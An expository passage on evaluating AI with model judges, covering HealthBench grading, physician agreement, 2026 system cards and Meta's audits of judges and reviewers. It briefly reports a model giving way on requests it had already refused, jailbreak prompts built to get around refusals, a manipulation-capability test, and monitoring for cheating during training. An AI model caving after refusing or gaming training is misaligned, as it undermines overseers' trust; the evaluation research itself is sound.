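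When people disagree about values, a model judge that applies a rule consistently still can't settle whose rule to apply. Leaving the rule vague doesn't make the judge neutral. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic deliberately left "harmlessness" undefined when it collected human preferences in 2022, to encourage diverse views. Later research found that preference datasets still tend to reflect Western and majority perspectives. People therefore have to choose the criteria openly, and a team should report results separately for the groups that disagree.

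Simulated customers can reveal a chatbot's faults before launch, but they can't confirm that real customers are more satisfied or return fewer products. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range it associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. To support a claim about real customers, a company could randomly assign them to the old or new chatbot and compare what they do.

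In medicine, law and other fields where a wrong answer can do serious harm, experts should do all four jobs because ordinary raters may not recognise the error. But expert time is scarce, so these checks can be too small. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that explain to simulated patients what to do after they leave hospital. The physicians who rated the quality of these conversations had only 20 cases in common. The 95% range was −0.09 to 0.49 for the rank correlation between physicians, and 0.07 to 0.46 for the judge's correlation with physicians. With ranges this wide, the judge could be as good as another physician or clearly worse.

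### HealthBench as a test of the procedure

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, experts write the criteria and a model applies them. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, most generated by models. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark of clinical cases adapted to China, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

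Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria the answer meets, and then

score = total points for the criteria met / maximum possible points

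Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points and a penalty of 8 for dangerous advice. An answer that meets all three criteria but gives the dangerous advice scores (15 − 8) / 15 = 47%. A safe answer that meets only the 5-point criterion scores 33%. A good average can therefore include answers that should never reach a patient. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, yet their worst-case performance was a third lower.

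OpenAI compared the grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 60,896 physician verdicts about whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709. Macro-F1 is the average of a grader's separate scores on "met" and "not met", and a perfect score is 1. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of the physicians' verdicts, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

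GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, but physicians disagree with each other on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so removing the strictest ones would change little. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details would help somewhat, but most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

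The comparison also covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Its 60,896 verdicts therefore don't measure how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

Much closer agreement is possible. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics each made 1,296 criterion-level judgments on answers to 159 items. The automated grader had a macro-F1 of 0.930 against their majority vote, compared with an average of 0.904 for individual physicians against their colleagues. But all the answers came from one model, and the researchers did not validate the grader on the benchmark's other type of item, standardised scenarios.

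Criteria can also be medically correct but badly constructed. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with 525 conversations. Some of its criteria give full credit for "at least one of the following", so if a 6-point criterion lists three actions, an answer that mentions only one gets all 6 points. Other criteria require "all of the following", so an answer that meets two out of three gets nothing. Dixit and Hosseini split both kinds into separate items, so that each of the three actions would earn 2 points, and had models grade the same answers again. The scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, but their order stayed the same. Only clinicians could say which version better reflects the quality of the answers, and Dixit and Hosseini left that to future work.

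They also had five models look for flaws in the rubrics. By majority vote, the models flagged 89% of the conversations as lacking a criterion that the prompt implied. Because the five often disagreed about individual flaws, this figure is a poor estimate of how many gaps there are, though it is a good reason for physicians to look for them. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench because physicians weighted the criteria by their own judgment, with no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

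A model may also be able to write the evaluation criteria. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) ranks AI-written clinical notes using rubrics written by clinicians and by a model, then compares the rankings. The median Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two rankings order the same items, was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and the model, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.44 means that two rankings put 72% of pairs in the same order. The model's rankings agreed with a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did, but neither comparison would reveal a requirement missing from all the rubrics.

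Agnoli and colleagues applied HealthBench to a new kind of output, the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. GPT-4.1 awarded the Overviews 38.2% of the available points. The researchers had checked GPT-4.1's grading only on answers that physicians had already graded for HealthBench, and nobody with medical training graded a sample of the Overviews. The researchers checked their method more thoroughly when measuring whether the cited pages supported Google's statements, which their own coders could judge. The coders checked 100 statements by hand and disagreed with the automatic classifier on 19. In 16 of these, the classifier had rejected a statement that the coders thought the page supported. After correcting for the classifier's errors, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of cited statements were supported.

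Under the procedure above, HealthBench is suitable for comparing versions of a medical chatbot on questions like those in the benchmark, provided the chatbot's answers resemble the ones on which physicians checked the grader. It isn't enough to justify releasing a new model, because physicians wrote the criteria but haven't seen that model's answers. It also doesn't measure whether patients understand the advice, follow it or get better.

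### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's September card describes both human and automated judgment. Crowdworkers choose between answers to help improve the models, and take part in safety evaluation and adversarial testing. To test long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user with harmful aims, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. Each risk area has its own grading rubric.

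The experts also read transcripts, which gave them information the scores lacked. In long conversations, Mythos 5.1 scored about as well overall as the earlier Mythos 5, but the experts noticed that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes gave way on something it had already refused. In tests with a single message, 94.67% of answers counted as harmless when the model ran without additional instructions. The percentage alone doesn't show that Anthropic grades this test strictly, or that many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

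The card's paragraph on crowdworkers doesn't give the number of people or judgments, or the share of training labels that came from people. The description of the long-conversation test doesn't identify who or what applied the rubrics. Anthropic is more specific about monitoring during training, where Claude Opus 4.8 looked for cheating.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports many safety tests based on difficult conversations from actual use. The main measure is the share of answers that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. People contributed some of the challenging requests through red-teaming, while attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around the model's refusals. OpenAI generated half of these prompts with an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data, a sensible way to make the test more independent of training.

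In its sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks, OpenAI explains what the scores mean, but not who or what assigned them. Neither company's description of its harmful-request tests includes an agreement rate between the grader and people. OpenAI warns that its graders and policies change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards. Automated scores also depend on the test's settings as well as on the model. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22 because the original test was misconfigured.

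Rufus-Air, the open recipe that used no new human annotation, is clearer about its training signal. It names the public reward model that scored the answers, so outsiders can examine that model.

### People and a judge under the same audit

A team that keeps people in its evaluation also needs to know how accurate they are. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta measured the accuracy of both human reviewers and a panel of judge models. Both groups labelled real conversations in which Meta's business agents answered customers on behalf of merchants, using each merchant's catalogue, prices and procedures. The same auditors checked both sets of labels.

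The main measure was

net detection rate = share of real failures caught − share of good conversations wrongly flagged

The share of failures a judge catches, minus the share of good conversations it wrongly flags, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. Suppose a judge catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 15% of good conversations, a difference of 0.55. If the true failure rate falls 10 points, from 30% to 20%, the measured rate falls only 5.5 points, from 31.5% to 26%.

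Luo and Gao distinguish conversations in which the agent could have answered and didn't from those in which the merchant had never supplied the information. The net detection rates were:

| | Agent's own failure | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, first audit | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Judge, final audit | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| People, final audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Meta had used the judge for more than a year before the first audit. Measurements of its separate parts had looked acceptable, but the judge detected the agent's own failures no better than chance.

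By the final audit, people were better at detecting the agent's failures and the judge was better at detecting missing information. Luo and Gao suggest that systematically checking a merchant's records may suit automation. But in another set of readings, which followed one agent in one market for four and a half months, people were ahead on all four measures, including missing information, at both the start and the end. The judge caught up considerably, and its deficit on the agent's own failures shrank from 0.48 to 0.09.

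Over the next ten weeks, the judge lost about two-fifths of its gain on missing information, and the other readings barely moved. After that, the reviewers' labels no longer differed from the auditors'. Luo and Gao conclude that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers had become perfect.

Meta also combined the two. A reviewer labels the conversation without seeing the judge's label, and if the two agree, the label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer reads both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. On whether the agent had completed the customer's task, accuracy was:

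| | Judge alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Luo and Gao argue for keeping the people, the judge and the audit that checks both. Their results come from ordinary operations at one company, without a controlled comparison or confidence intervals, so part of the advantage may be luck. The combined process can also miss an error that the reviewer and the judge share, because it doesn't reach the stronger reviewer. Only an audit that includes conversations on which the two agreed could find it.

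The audits helped people improve too. Regular tests with known answers led Meta to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. On one product, the share of information gaps caught rose from 24% to 81% after an investigation.

Luo and Gao recommend remeasuring the net detection rate after any change to the product, its users, the labelling guidelines, the way auditors settle the correct labels, the judge's prompt or the judge's underlying model. The customer-service company could use the same list to decide when its weekly tests need new human labels.

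### What to disclose about a judge

Readers can't evaluate a judge's score if they don't know how the team chose and checked the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues propose a standard form with 45 questions on five "cards". The cards cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the judge's setup, the tests and adjustments made before the final version, and the evidence that the scores are valid. The last card also covers the harm an incorrect result could do.

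Some of the most useful questions are about facts that readers couldn't infer from the results. A team should report how many models and prompts it tried, because the best of ten combinations will look better than it is. It should give the judge's exact version and the date of use, because developers can change or withdraw a model without notice. It should also explain what the criteria miss and whose values they reflect. Chehbouni and colleagues particularly warn against assuming that a judge is valid for a new task because an earlier study validated it on another.

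For the comparison described in the previous section, the customer-service company could publish the following:

- Claim: customers prefer the new chatbot's replies to the old one's. The test did not cover the accuracy of refund deadlines.
- Judge: the model, version, dates of use, settings and full prompt, with the number of other prompts and models tried.
- Role in training: whether this judge, or a model trained on its labels, also supplied the training signal.
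- Human check: people labelled 300 pairs drawn at random from 5,000 and agreed with the judge on 75%. The company should add who they were and what instructions they had.
- Result: a win rate of 62% according to the judge and 55% after correction, with a 95% range of about 50% to 60%.
- Known errors: the judge probably favours longer replies.
- Next check: the date of the last human check and the changes that would require a new one.

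The form asks whether a team used its judge for data, training or evaluation, but not directly whether it used the same judge to both train and evaluate the model. The company should disclose this anyway, because it determines whether a rising score is good evidence that the model improved.

Chehbouni and colleagues based the form on research about summarisation, safety training and data labelling. They don't report testing whether it leads to better evaluations. Answering 45 questions for every weekly test would also be a lot of work, so the company could complete the form once and update only the answers that change.
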